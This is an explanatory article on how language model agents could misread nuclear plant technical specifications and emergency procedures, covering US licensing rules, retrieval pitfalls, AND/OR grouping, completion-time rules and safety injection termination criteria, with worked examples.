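# Language model agents reading nuclear emergency procedures, abnormal procedures and technical specifications

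## The procedures, the technical specifications and the language model agent

Control room crews at nuclear power plants follow written procedures for routine work, faults and accidents. Each plant's operating licence also contains technical specifications, which set out the limits, required actions and tests on which permission to run the reactor depends. These documents are long and full of conditions and cross-references, and a crew may have only minutes to find the passage that applies. A language model agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that can use tools, such as document search, plant data or simulator controls, over several steps. Given a fault, an agent can search for the relevant passage, set out what the crew has to do and, in a simulator, carry out those actions.

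An agent can also misread the paragraph without anyone intending harm. A misreading is an interpretation that differs from the governing text in a value, condition, scope, order or time limit. The governing text consists of the plant's own technical specifications as currently amended (the licensed text) and the approved current revision of each of its procedures. These two parts differ in legal status.

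### A steam generator tube leak

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows at high pressure through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators. It boils the water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube cracks, slightly radioactive water seeps into the steam, and a radiation monitor downstream sets off an alarm.

The crew turns first to the alarm response procedure, which is often a page or two for a single alarm. It gives the setpoint, the likely causes, the first checks and the procedure to use next, which here is the abnormal operating procedure for a tube leak. Abnormal procedures cover faults and disturbances that do not require the emergency procedures, or do not yet require them. The crew estimates the leak rate, identifies the leaking steam generator and monitors whether the pumps that top up the reactor coolant can keep up with the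 leak. Past certain thresholds, the crew shuts the reactor down in an orderly way or trips it by dropping the control rods.

The technical specifications apply at the same time. Their limits bind the plant whenever it is in the operating conditions they cover, so operators do not open them at a given stage as they would a procedure. In the current standard version for reactors of the Westinghouse design, leakage through any one steam generator may not exceed 150 gallons a day. If the crew estimates 200, the plant no longer meets a limiting condition for operation. The crew then has a fixed time to shut down the reactor, whatever pace the abnormal procedure allows.

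When the steam generator tube breaks, coolant pressure falls, the reactor trips and the emergency cooling pumps start. The crew moves from the abnormal procedure to the emergency operating procedure that follows a trip or a safety system actuation. This procedure is organised by plant symptoms, so the operators can respond without first identifying the accident. They confirm that the automatic systems have worked, compare readings, and move to the tube rupture procedure when the readings match its entry conditions. There they isolate the steam generator with the broken tube, then cool and depressurise the reactor until the flow through the break stops. Each step gives an expected result and, under "response not obtained", what to do if that result does not occur.

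An agent that answers questions during this event therefore has to choose the right documents first. At a leak rate of 200 gallons a day, it needs both the abnormal procedure and the technical specifications. Ten minutes after the trip, an answer that matches the abnormal procedure exactly could still be wrong because it comes from the wrong document.

### Technical specifications as licence text

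Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36) sets out what US technical specifications must contain. The wording in force in July 2026 appears in *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the code. Every power reactor licence includes technical specifications, which derive from the safety analysis report. In that report, the plant's owner shows that the design can withstand a set of postulated accidents. In an example from Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) training material, if the analysis uses a maximum reactor coolant system pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the plant gets a limit of 1,325. Once the Commission has approved the specifications, they are attached to the operating licence. Even a small error in reading such a limit is serious, because beyond it the plant may be in a state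 that nobody has analysed.

The rule sorts the contents of an operating plant's specifications into five categories:

- safety limits, together with the settings of the automatic devices that protect them
- limiting conditions for operation
- surveillance requirements, meaning tests, calibrations and inspections
- design features
- administrative controls, which include provisions on procedures, records and reporting

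The first two categories both contain "limits", but the consequences of crossing them differ. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, it must shut down, and it may not restart until the Commission authorises it. A limiting condition for operation sets "the lowest functional capability or performance levels" of equipment that safe operation requires. If the plant does not meet the condition, it must shut down or follow any remedial action the technical specifications permit until it meets the condition again. Deciding whether the plant meets the condition sometimes requires judgement. NRC's *Operability Guidance* describes a separate process for assessing whether equipment, and the support systems it depends on, still complies.

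The technical specifications are accompanied by a second text, the bases, which gives the reasons for each limit. Under 50.36 an applicant must submit a summary of the bases, but that summary does not become part of the technical specifications. The bases discuss the same equipment in fuller, more ordinary prose, so a search tool may well match a plainly worded question to them more closely than to the terse licence text. The tool can then return the explanation of a limit instead of the limit itself.

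The plant's owner changes the licensed text by applying for a licence amendment under 10 CFR 50.90. The NRC reviews the application, often asking further questions, before it issues the amendment. One amendment to licence DPR-46, held by the Cooper plant in Nebraska, came with a sixteen-entry list of pages to remove and insert (NRC, 1992). The new pages have the same numbers as the ones they replace, including pages 114 to 122, and only an amendment number and a vertical line in the margin mark what is new. A folder containing both versions therefore has two pages numbered 114 on the same subject, only one of which is legally binding.

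The generic version is just as easy to confuse with the licensed one. The NRC publishes standard technical specifications for each main reactor design, and plants adapt them. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory compared a sample from the Farley plant with the Westinghouse standard in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025) and found nearly identical numbering. The values and conditions under the same number can still differ. One reason is that 50.36 sets four criteria for which items need a limiting condition, but plants licensed before August 1995 need not propose changes to their specifications to satisfy them.

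Amendments may also start to arrive faster. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) summarises new hearing rules for contested proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026. The rules generally put licence amendments on a track that usually takes twelve months, and reserve a faster track for certain cases, including amendments that adopt an already approved change to the standard specifications. With shorter reviews, a stored copy of the licensed text would go out of date sooner.

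### Procedures as controlled plant documents

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required plant owners to reanalyse accidents and rewrite their emergency procedures. The owners of each reactor type worked together to produce generic guidelines, which each plant then turned into its own procedures, with its own valve names, instrument ranges and setpoints. These procedures are controlled documents. Each has a revision number, and the plant reviews and approves every revision before crews may use it. The procedures are not part of the licence text, but they carry legal weight because the administrative controls in the technical specifications require the plant to have and implement them.

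10 CFR 50.59 limits the changes a plant may make to a procedure by itself. According to eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, a plant may alter its equipment, or procedures as its safety analysis report describes them, without a licence amendment if the change does not require a change to the technical specifications and does not meet any of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an analysed accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of such an accident or malfunction. Two cover a new type of accident and a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover a change to a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material and a departure from the approved method of analysis.

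Suppose operators must complete a step within ten minutes of a tube rupture because the safety analysis assumes they will. The plant can reword that step for clarity without the NRC's approval. Moving it behind three other steps, so that crews reach it at minute fifteen, could increase the consequences of the accident, and the plant would then need approval first. The order of steps can therefore matter legally as well as technically, and an agent that reorders them while summarising a procedure has made a change that a human author would have had to evaluate.

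Because of the first condition, technical specifications never change by this route. NRC guidance treats the rule as permission to make changes, but only those that don't require a change to the specifications. For permitted changes, the plant keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC brief descriptions at least every two years. The NRC may therefore learn of a procedure revision long after crews began to use it, so the current wording is best checked in the plant's own document control system rather than in public files.

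The NRC may soon loosen the eight criteria. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let plants use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change some methods of analysis without prior review if they run an acceptable programme for validating their models. Neither change would let a plant edit its technical specifications on its own authority. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman expected the Commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October 2026 the NRC finalised its first major reactor rule change under the same executive order, a separate rule on data from demonstration reactors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*.

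The conditions attached to a British nuclear site licence are short and largely standard. They contain no plant limits, so an agent that searched the licence for a leakage limit would not find one. Instead, one condition requires the operator to derive "operating rules" from its own safety case and to keep within them. The regulator can approve particular rules, which the operator may not then change without the regulator's consent.

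### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Nobody can write limits for every accident, and US law allows for that. In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) (eCFR, June 2026) lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is "immediately apparent". NRC's *Staff Requirements* (1982) records that the Commission voted 5–0 in July 1982 to publish the proposal for such a rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) lists nearly all the paragraphs of 50.54 as conditions in every power reactor operating licence, so the licence itself includes the permission to depart from it.

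Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone acts. The NRC explained in *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* that this is a minimum rank. At a plant that has permanently closed, a certified fuel handler may approve the departure instead. Under the parallel rule for plants licensed under the newer Part 53, also in the eCFR, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve it too. A separate paragraph, 50.54(dd), covers national security emergencies, which only Congress or the President can establish.

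The third test in paragraph (x) depends on what the people in the control room can see at that moment, so an agent's reading carries unusual weight. If an agent finds a permitted remedial action that the crew overlooked, the ground for departing from the licence may disappear. If it misreads the specifications and reports that no permitted action exists, it gives the senior operator a false reason to depart. A person must approve any departure, whatever the agent reports.

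### Language models, agents and retrieval

A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large body of text and can continue any text it is given, one fragment at a time. Mapes and colleagues define it as a model designed to understand and generate text like a human. By itself, it can draw only on what it retained from training and the words in the current request. Training is a poor source for a plant limit because the training text may include the standard specifications, superseded amendments and the specifications of dozens of other plants, and the model's output does not show which of them a number came from.

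An agent consists of a language model and ordinary program code that runs it in a loop. The code gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request, for instance to read the present leak rate from the plant computer. The code carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes another request, perhaps to search the technical specifications, or gives a final answer. Each request builds on earlier results. If the first request returns the total leak rate for all the steam generators, but the limit applies to each one, the answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct.

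Most document search for language models uses retrieval-augmented generation, which finds passages in a collection and gives them to the model along with the question. Usually, a program cuts the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It then converts the question the same way and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The main advantage for a nuclear plant is that the collection can hold the current revision of each document without retraining the model.

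But similarity measures subject matter, not authority, so the old page 114 and the new page 114 would score almost the same. Cutting the text also separates things that belong together, such as a limit and the note that suspends it. Mapes and colleagues sorted the retrieval failures they saw into four types: the search fetched the wrong document, nobody had verified that the source text was accurate, the model answered from its training instead of the retrieved passage, or the model made something up. The second type matters here because many licensing documents exist only as scans. In the NRC's electronic copy of the 1992 amendment, the "No." before the amendment number has a zero in place of the letter "o", and software that confuses a letter with a digit can also confuse one digit with another.

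### Finding, advising and acting

Agents can serve a control room in three ways, and the same misreading has worse consequences in each than in the one before. The tube leak is a realistic example. Earlier versions of the Westinghouse standard specifications allowed a leak of 500 gallons a day through any one steam generator, but the current version allows 150. Suppose that the collection still contains an old page and the leak is 200 gallons a day.

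When an agent that only finds text retrieves an outdated page, it shows the operator the page itself. The operator reads "500 gallons per day" in context, with the amendment number at the foot, and has a fair chance of noticing that the page is out of date. The operator can check it against the controlled copy and loses a few minutes. A page that the search missed is harder to notice, because the operator has nothing to compare.

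An agent that advises on a step has already applied the text to the plant. It answers that the leak is within limits and operation may continue. The answer doesn't show the 500, so the operator could find it only by redoing the reading that the agent was supposed to save. The best models that Mapes and colleagues tested in 2025 reached accuracies as high as 100%, but they gave incorrect answers after slight changes to the prompt, so two operators who worded the question differently might have received different advice. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. If the crew relies on the wrong answer about the leak, the plant keeps running with a cracked tube past the time its licence allows.

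If the agent operates the controls, the misreading affects the plant itself, because the agent keeps the reactor at power. After the rupture, a similar mistake about which steam generator has failed would lead it to isolate a sound one, which removes a means of cooling and leaves the broken one open. Later steps then start from a plant state that their authors did not expect, and reading those steps correctly does not undo the damage. In a simulator, the run can be repeated. In a real US control room, a person has to operate the controls, because the operator licensing rules in the eCFR forbid anyone to perform the function of an operator or senior operator without an NRC licence.

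## Nested conditions and time limits in a technical specification

Much of a plant's technical specifications consists of short tables. Each limiting condition for operation (LCO) has a statement of when it applies and a three-column table of actions. The left column lists the Conditions, which are the ways the plant can fail to meet the limit. The middle column gives the required actions, and the right column gives their completion times. An operator who finds a pump out of service looks for the matching Condition and reads across.

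The rules for reading the tables are in separate sections at the front, so a search that returns only the right table leaves them out. In NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (NUREG-1431, Revision 5, 2021), Section 1.2 covers the words AND and OR, Section 1.3 covers completion times, and Section 3.0 contains the rules that apply to every limiting condition. Plants adapt their own text from this standard, so its worked examples are a fair sample of what an agent would have to read.

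### AND, OR and indentation

The technical specifications use only two logical connectors, AND and OR, and their position on the page, rather than brackets, shows which actions belong together. A connector aligned with the left edge of the action numbers joins the main choices, and one further to the right joins parts of a single choice. The numbering shows the same grouping. A.1, A.2 and A.3 are main choices, while A.2.1 and A.2.2 are parts of A.2.

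NRC's Example 1.2-2 has three levels. A plant that does not meet the limiting condition can trip something (A.1), align something (A.3) or take a longer route through A.2. The longer route requires a verification (A.2.1) and, in addition, either a reduction (A.2.2.1) or another task (A.2.2.2). With brackets in place of indentation, the example becomes:

`A.1 OR (A.2.1 AND (A.2.2.1 OR A.2.2.2)) OR A.3`

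Indentation is easy to lose. In plain text extracted from the NRC's PDF, the indents shrink to a space or two, and many programs that prepare text for search strip leading spaces altogether. What remains is a single column of five actions with AND and OR between them. Most programming languages apply AND before OR, and a model that falls back on that convention groups the actions differently:

`A.1 OR (A.2.1 AND A.2.2.1) OR A.2.2.2 OR A.3`

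Now A.2.2.2 is enough by itself. The crew may or may not have done each of the five actions, which gives 32 combinations. The two readings agree on 30 of them. They differ on the two in which the crew has done A.2.2.2 but none of A.1, A.2.1 and A.3, with or without A.2.2.1.

| Actions the crew has done | As written | With AND applied first |
|---|---|---|
| A.2.2.2 only | Not complete | Complete |
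| A.2.2.1 and A.2.2.2 | Not complete | Complete |
| A.2.1 and A.2.2.2 | Complete | Complete |
| A.2.2.1 only | Not complete | Not complete |

Someone who tested the agent on ten of the 32 combinations, chosen at random, would have about a 47% chance of missing both errors. With twenty combinations, the chance would still be 13%. Testing all 32 would reveal both errors, but the agent would still score 94% for getting 30 right, which could look like a pass.

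In use, the error would probably matter more often than 2 times in 32, because crews do not choose combinations at random. They pick a route and stop when they have done enough. An agent with the wrong grouping would offer four routes, including A.2.2.2 with no verification. That is less work than the proper route through A.2, so a busy crew has a reason to prefer it. In both combinations, the agent accepts as complete work that is incomplete under the specification.

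A model that simply worked from left to right would make the same two errors and two more. The new errors would prompt a crew that had done A.1, with or without A.2.1, to take unnecessary further action. This would waste effort but leave the plant within its licence.

Text extraction preserves the action numbers, which are enough to restore the grouping because A.2.2.1 can belong only under A.2.2. Connectors elsewhere in the tables have no such numbers. In Example 1.3-7, an AND in the completion time column joins "1 hour" to "once per 8 hours thereafter", and a few lines below it an AND in the next column joins A.1 to A.2. If the columns run together, an agent can distinguish the two ANDs only by the surrounding wording.

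The nearest measurement of this kind of loss comes from gas plants. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes a prototype that used an image-reading model to rebuild control logic from PDF printouts. Over 6,979 pages, only about half of the connections the model reported were correct (a precision of 0.51). Control diagrams are much harder to read than a table with numbered actions, and an agent would probably do far better on the table. The plants' control engineers pointed out that the software used to draw the diagrams could export the same logic as structured data, so nobody needed to read the printouts. The same remedy may work for technical specifications.

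### What a completion time measures

Many required actions tell the crew to move the plant to another operating mode. The six modes run from power operation (Mode 1) through startup (Mode 2), hot standby (Mode 3), hot shutdown (Mode 4) and cold shutdown (Mode 5) to refuelling (Mode 6). In Mode 3 the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still at 350°F or above. In Mode 5 the coolant is at 200°F or below. Both temperatures appear in the standard in square brackets, which mark values that each plant sets for itself.

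Example 1.3-1 has two required actions, to be in Mode 3 within 6 hours and in Mode 5 within 36 hours. Both times run from the moment the plant enters the Condition. Because the actions look like successive stages, a reader may add the times together and wrongly allow 42 hours to reach Mode 5. NRC warns against this mistake in the example itself, with the words "not 42 hours". A plant that reaches Mode 3 after 3 hours has 33 hours left to reach Mode 5. A plant already in Mode 3 when it enters the Condition has the full 36 hours.

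A model may well get this example right, because its training text could easily include the public document that contains the warning. But NRC's *Certificate of Compliance No. 1014 Appendix A*, which covers a storage system for spent fuel, has an Example 1.3-1 with nearly the same wording and different numbers. The times are 12 and 36 hours, and the warning is against adding them to get 48. An agent that retrieved this page would report the wrong limit, even though the rule it learned was right.

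An agent can also start the clock at the wrong time. Unless the text specifies otherwise, a completion time begins when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant does not meet the limiting condition and the plant enters the Condition. If a pump fails at 02:00 and the plant computer logs the fault at once, but the operator makes the determination at 03:30, the clock starts at 03:30. An agent with access to plant data would find the 02:00 entry more easily, and counting from it would set the deadline 90 minutes early, which is wrong but cautious. If the agent counted from a maintenance request filed at 06:00, it would give the crew two and a half hours more than the licence allows.

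Some completion times specify when the clock starts. One action in LCO 3.8.1, on electrical power, applies when a diesel generator is out of service and the backup for equipment it powers is also inoperable. The crew then has four hours from discovering that both problems exist together to declare the equipment powered by the generator inoperable. If the generator fails at noon and the crew finds the backup pump inoperable at 18:00, the deadline is 22:00. An agent that counted from noon would put the deadline at 16:00, two hours before the crew knew about the pump.

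Time limits with the same number of hours can also follow different rules. Example 1.3-6 offers a choice between a test "once per 8 hours" and a power reduction within "8 hours". After the first test, each later interval may run 25% longer, to 10 hours. The first test and the power reduction get no extra time. A completion time of "Immediately" means the crew has to pursue the action without delay and in a controlled manner.

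People have needed help with these rules too. Honcharik's *Summary of October 16, 2012, Public Meeting* describes a discussion between NRC staff and the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, about a proposed change titled "Clarify Use and Application Rules".

### When a second component fails

Example 1.3-2 concerns a system with more than one pump. Under Condition A, one pump is inoperable and the plant has 7 days to restore it. If the pump is not restored in that time, Condition B requires the plant to be in Mode 3 within 6 hours and in Mode 5 within 36 hours.

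Suppose pump 1 fails on day 0 and pump 2 on day 5. Condition A covers only one inoperable pump, and the table has no row for two, so LCO 3.0.3, the default shutdown rule, applies. The crew has an hour to start shutting down the reactor, while the 7-day clock for Condition A continues to run. A reader could easily make the mistake of applying Condition A to each pump separately, which would give pump 2 until day 12.

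If the crew repairs one of the pumps four hours later, the plant can leave LCO 3.0.3 and continue under Condition A, but the 7-day completion time does not restart for the pump that is still out of service. If the crew repaired pump 1, Section 1.3 allows an extension for pump 2, up to the original completion time plus 24 hours or a full completion time counted from the discovery that pump 2 had failed, whichever is earlier. If the crew repaired pump 2 instead, there is no extension for pump 1.

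| Pump 2 fails on | Pump repaired | Deadline for the other pump |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Pump 1 | Day 8 |
| Day 0.5 | Pump 1 | Day 7.5 |
| Day 5 | Pump 2 | Day 7 |

An agent that restarted the clock would answer day 12 in the first case, which is four days too late. An agent that did not account for the extension would answer day 7 in every case. The plant could then lose a day of operation, but it would not exceed a limit.

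Several time limits can run at once when different equipment fails. In Example 1.3-3, the plant has 7 days to restore a train (one of the duplicate sets of equipment) of function X, 72 hours to restore a train of function Y, and 72 hours to restore either if both are out. If the X train fails on day 0 and the Y train on day 2, the limit for X ends on day 7, and the limits for Y and for the pair both end on day 5. If the plant restores the Y train by day 5, those two limits no longer apply, and it still has until day 7 to restore the X train.

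A plant could alternate between these Conditions and meet every completion time without ever meeting the limiting condition itself. The NRC acknowledges this in the text below the table and requires the plant to have administrative controls on the total time. An agent could therefore encode every row of the table correctly and still approve a pattern of operation that the text forbids.

A note can also change how the time limit is counted. Examples 1.3-4 and 1.3-5 both allow 4 hours to restore inoperable valves, and their tables are almost identical, but a note above the table in 1.3-5 allows "separate Condition entry" for each inoperable valve. This gives each valve its own clock, whereas all the valves in 1.3-4 share one.

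The dropped note would be hard to catch with these examples. Suppose one valve fails at 08:00 and another at 11:00, and the crew restores the first by 11:30. The second valve has until 15:00, whether the note applies or, without it, the extension rule. With a completion time of 7 days, the deadlines would differ. If components failed on day 0 and day 5, and the crew repaired the first on day 6, the second would have until day 12 with the note but only until day 8 under the extension rule. Someone checking an agent's reading would need to test it with longer completion times than the standard's example uses.

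### LCO 3.0.3, the default shutdown rule

LCO 3.0.3 applies when a plant does not meet a limiting condition and one of three things is true: the crew has not met the associated actions, no action in the table fits the situation, or the table calls for LCO 3.0.3 directly. The crew then has 1 hour to start moving the plant to a mode in which the limit no longer applies. The plant must be in Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 hours and Mode 5 within 37 hours. All four times run from the same moment, so it would be a mistake to add them up, which would give 58 hours for Mode 5.

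If corrective work brings the plant back within the limiting condition, or within a row of its action table, the crew can stop the shutdown. That is why repairing one pump after four hours was enough in the example above.

Missing this rule causes the largest error in the pump example. LCO 3.0.3 does not appear in the table, so an agent that has retrieved only the table will pick the closest row, "One pump inoperable". It would then allow up to 7 days for repairs when the plant has 7 hours to reach Mode 3. A smaller error is to use the 6 and 36 hours from Condition B instead of the 7 and 37 in LCO 3.0.3, which would send the crew to each mode an hour early.

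The time limits may also soon differ between plants. The Technical Specifications Task Force drafts generic changes to the standard, known as travelers, which plants can adopt by licence amendment. *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* (Honcharik, 2024) describes a draft, TSTF-585, that would lengthen the one-hour delay in LCO 3.0.3 to 6 hours, or to 24 hours if a risk assessment found continued operation acceptable. At that meeting, NRC staff asked for a fuller safety justification and the task force planned another revision, so the final limits may differ from the draft.

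The NRC has since approved Revision 5 of TSTF-585, which PWROG, an owners' group for pressurised water reactors, lists among approved travelers in its *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025). Callaway, a plant in Missouri, has applied to adopt the change, according to NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026). If the NRC grants the amendment, Callaway's default shutdown rule will differ from that of a similar plant that has not adopted the change.

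Even "the current standard" is ambiguous, because the NRC's web page *Standard Technical Specifications* offers both Revision 5 and a version updated with the generic changes approved since then. A model trained mostly on older text would have seen the one-hour delay many times and the new rule rarely, if at all.

### Misreadings that the format invites

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well language models handle nested required actions or overlapping completion times from technical specifications. Nuclear benchmarks mostly test other things. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) uses the NRC's generic fundamentals examination, which has no questions on technical specifications or emergency procedures. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests knowledge of nuclear engineering. Mapes and colleagues worked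 with technical specifications, but the failures they classified were in retrieval, not in grouping actions or counting hours.

Most of the misreadings below are therefore inferred from the text. The format makes these mistakes possible, but nobody knows how often current models make them.

- Wrong grouping of AND and OR (derived). Fu and Gabriel observed a model losing logical connections, but in control diagrams from gas plants.
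- Wrong document or version (observed). Mapes and colleagues saw searches fetch the wrong document. With completion times, the agent also needs to know which optional programmes the plant has adopted. In Example 1.3-8, a plant with an approved risk-informed programme may replace a 7-day limit with a calculated time of up to 30 days. At a plant without the programme, the same answer would break the licence.
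- Wrong number of components (derived). The agent applies a row written for one pump to two, or gives each valve its own clock when the table has no note that allows it.
- Wrong clock start (derived). The agent counts from the fault, from the maintenance request or from the end of the previous action.
- Overlooked notes (derived). Some notes turn on a single word. A test that is "only required to be performed in MODE 1" still has to be one the equipment would pass in Mode 2, so a known fault counts against the plant there. If the note has "met" in place of "performed", the fault does not count until Mode 1.
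- Overlooked general rules (derived). When a pump is inoperable only because its cooling water system has failed, LCO 3.0.6 normally requires the crew to follow the actions for the cooling water system but not those for the pump. The plant also has to check whether it has lost a safety function. An agent that read each table in isolation would tell the crew to follow both sets of actions.
- Wrong mode of applicability (derived). LCO 3.0.3 applies only in Modes 1 to 4, so an agent that invoked it in Mode 5 would be wrong however well it counted the hours. Mode can also change a time limit in an unexpected direction. If coolant pressure exceeds its safety limit in Mode 1 or 2, the crew has an hour to bring it back and be in Mode 3. In Modes 3 to 5, with the reactor already shut down, it has 5 minutes to bring the pressure back. An agent that assumed a shut-down reactor always gets more time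 would have this backwards.

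## Conditional steps in an emergency procedure

Technical specifications usually give a crew hours or days to act, but during an emergency procedure, the readings that a step depends on can change before the crew reaches the next step. A correct answer about a step can therefore be out of date a few minutes later.

### From events to symptoms

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) describes earlier emergency procedures as mostly covering one postulated accident each. The crew had to work out which accident it faced before it could choose a procedure. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the reactor coolant. Water was escaping, but the level in the pressuriser read high, so the operators thought the system was too full and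 cut back the emergency water injection. The coolant was boiling, and part of the core melted.

Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues write in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* that after the accident, every western country with a significant nuclear programme recognised the benefits of procedures organised by symptoms. Their plant, Point Lepreau in Canada, kept event-specific procedures for upsets whose cause the crew recognises and added a second set based on critical safety parameters.

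Language models readily offer a diagnosis when someone describes a set of symptoms. An agent that first names the accident and then picks steps to suit it is using the older method, in which a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong steps.

### How a step works

Rochester Gas and Electric's *SI Termination* is a 31-step procedure for stopping the safety injection (SI) pumps and stabilising the Ginna plant in New York. These emergency pumps force water into the reactor coolant system. The NRC's copy of Revision 8 dates from 1993, so the plant's current setpoints may differ.

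The crew works down the left column of each page, which lists the actions and expected responses. When a response does not occur, the crew follows the "response not obtained" column on the right and then returns to the next item on the left, unless instructed to go elsewhere. In Step 4, for example, the crew checks that at least two service water pumps are running. If not, it starts pumps as the power supply permits. If fewer than two are then running, it isolates part of the system, sends an operator to set up the normal shutdown alignment and skips to Step 7.

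Text extraction can separate the instructions in the right column from the checks they belong to in the left. Step 14b checks whether an instrument bus has power, and its right column ends with an instruction to put the bus on its maintenance supply. In the text extracted from the NRC's scan, that instruction appears below Step 14c, which checks for a running cooling water pump. An agent could therefore respond to a stopped pump by switching the bus's power supply. The instruction to start the pump appears further down, under a check of different pumps.

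Several other parts of the procedure affect how the crew reads a step:

- Cautions and notes come before the step they concern. The caution before Step 9 warns that opening a new water source before isolating the boric acid tanks may send water back into them. An agent that retrieved only the step would miss the reason for its order.
- Transitions send the crew to another step or document. "Go to" means leaving the current place, while "refer to" means using another document alongside it.
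- Continuous actions remain in force after the crew moves on. Asterisks mark four Ginna steps that begin with "Monitor", apparently for this reason.
- The foldout page lists conditions that can require action at any step, so the crew keeps it open beside the procedure.
- Critical safety function status trees sort plant readings by urgency for functions such as core cooling. A red result normally makes the crew leave its current procedure for one that restores the function.

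A note can suspend the rule that a red result on a status tree sends the crew to a function restoration procedure. Ginna's *Loss of All AC Power* begins with a note that crews should monitor the status trees for information only and should not use the function restoration procedures. An agent that had learned the rule but missed the note would leave the correct procedure at the first red result.

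### IF, WHEN, AND and OR

In NUREG-0899, its 1982 guidelines for preparing emergency procedures, the NRC recommended that each plant have its own writer's guide. US guides generally share a small set of rules for logic words, which they print in capitals:

- IF introduces a condition that may or may not occur, and WHEN introduces one that the crew expects.
- THEN separates the condition from the action. Writers should not use it to string one action onto another.
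- AND means that every condition must hold. OR means that at least one must hold, and both may.
- NOT marks a negative condition, and writers use it sparingly because readers can overlook it.
- Writers should avoid putting AND and OR in the same statement, and should put longer sets of conditions in a list.

Two published conditions show why the guides restrict mixed statements. The first comes from Ginna's summary of red results. Core cooling is red if the temperature at the core exit exceeds 1,200°F, or if it exceeds 700°F and the reactor vessel level is below 43% with no coolant pumps running. The second is in Salem Unit 1's *SGTR with LOCA*, a procedure for a steam generator tube rupture combined with a loss of coolant. It concerns a steam generator that nobody has isolated and that has lost its pressure or is losing it uncontrollably, provided the crew does not need it to cool the reactor.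 With brackets, the two conditions are:

`above 1,200°F OR (above 700°F AND vessel level below 43%)`

`(pressure lost OR pressure falling uncontrollably) AND not needed for cooling`

AND must be applied before OR in the Ginna condition, but after it in the Salem condition. An agent that always applied AND first would wrongly include a steam generator at Salem that had lost its pressure and that the crew still needed. If it always applied OR first, a core exit temperature of 1,250°F with a vessel level of 50% would not count as red at Ginna. The engineering sense and the layout show which grouping the writers meant, but text extraction can remove the layout, as it can the indentation in technical specifications.

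### When to stop safety injection

If the crew stops safety injection too early, the core may lose the water that keeps it cool. If the pumps run too long, they can fill the pressuriser and force water out through its relief valves. The foldout page in the Rochester Gas and Electric procedure gives four criteria for stopping, all of which must hold.

| Criterion | Normal containment | Adverse containment |
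|---|---|---|
| Subcooling margin | Above 0°F on the normal curve | Above 0°F on the adverse curve |
| Heat sink | Total feed flow to intact steam generators above 200 gallons a minute, or level above 5% in at least one | The same flow, or level above 25% in at least one |
| Coolant pressure | Above 1,625 psig, and stable or increasing | Above 1,825 psig, and stable or increasing |
| Pressuriser level | Above 5% | Above 30% |

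Subcooling is how far the coolant's temperature is below its boiling point at its current pressure. To calculate it, the crew reads the boiling point at the measured pressure from the curve and subtracts the core exit temperature. The crew uses the heat sink criterion to check that the steam generators can still remove heat. The unit "psig" means pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

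Conditions are adverse when pressure in the containment building exceeds 4 psig or radiation there exceeds 100,000 roentgens an hour. Steam, heat and radiation can make the instruments less accurate, so the setpoints for adverse conditions allow for larger measurement errors.

For normal conditions, the criteria become:

`margin > 0°F AND (feed flow > 200 OR steam generator level > 5%) AND pressure > 1,625 AND pressure stable or increasing AND pressuriser level > 5%`

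Suppose containment pressure is 2 psig and the subcooling margin is positive on both curves. Feed flow is 250 gallons a minute, and the highest steam generator level is 3%. Coolant pressure is steady at 1,700 psig, and the pressuriser level is 20%. The steam generator level is too low to meet the heat sink criterion, but the feed flow is high enough to meet it. The other three criteria also hold, so the crew can stop safety injection.

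| Plant readings | Misreading | Correct answer | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | OR in the heat sink criterion read as AND | Stop | Keep running |
| As above, but coolant pressure is falling | Pressure trend left out | Keep running | Stop |
| As above, but containment pressure is 6 psig | Normal setpoints used | Keep running | Stop |
| As above | Pressuriser setpoint of 5% read as 54% | Stop | Keep running |

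If the containment pressure is 6 psig and the other readings are unchanged, two criteria fail because the coolant pressure is below 1,825 and the pressuriser level is below 30%. An agent that used the normal setpoints would wrongly stop the pumps, even though its logic was right.

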